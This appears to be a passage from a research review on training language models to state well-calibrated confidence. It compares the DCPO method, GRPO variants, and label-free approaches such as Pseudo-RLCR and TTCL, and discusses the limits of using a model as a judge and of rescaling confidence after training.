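Countdown is well suited to using a model as a judge because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Reaching 45 from 3, 5, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but anyone can verify that (7 − 3) × 5 + 25 = 45. A model that solves these puzzles poorly can still judge answers fairly well. The approach helps less when checking is about as hard as solving, as it often is for a long proof or a question about an obscure fact. A short program could check Countdown answers perfectly, so the experiment is useful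 mainly as a test of the idea.

### Training calibration with labels

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training objectives, so their method, DCPO, trains them separately. A reward for correctness trains the reasoning and the answer, and a reward for calibration trains the part of the response that expresses confidence. In their experiments, DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

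DCPO addresses calibration more directly than any of the other remedies, but it needs an answer key and, unlike them, is not designed to prevent the collapse that internal rewards cause. Bereket and Leskovec also got good calibration from true outcomes once they dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce well-calibrated stated confidence when the reward includes real outcomes.

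The Pseudo-RLCR baseline replaces the true outcomes with a majority vote, which removes the information that calibration depends on. TTCL also trains stated confidence without labels, and it has the same problem if the model's agreement with itself is its only evidence.

A developer with a few hundred labelled problems could instead train without labels and rescale the model's confidence afterwards, much as temperature scaling does for classifiers. This could correct average overconfidence but not restore discrimination between right and wrong answers. If training has raised the vote share to 1 on every problem, any rescaling gives right and wrong answers the same value.
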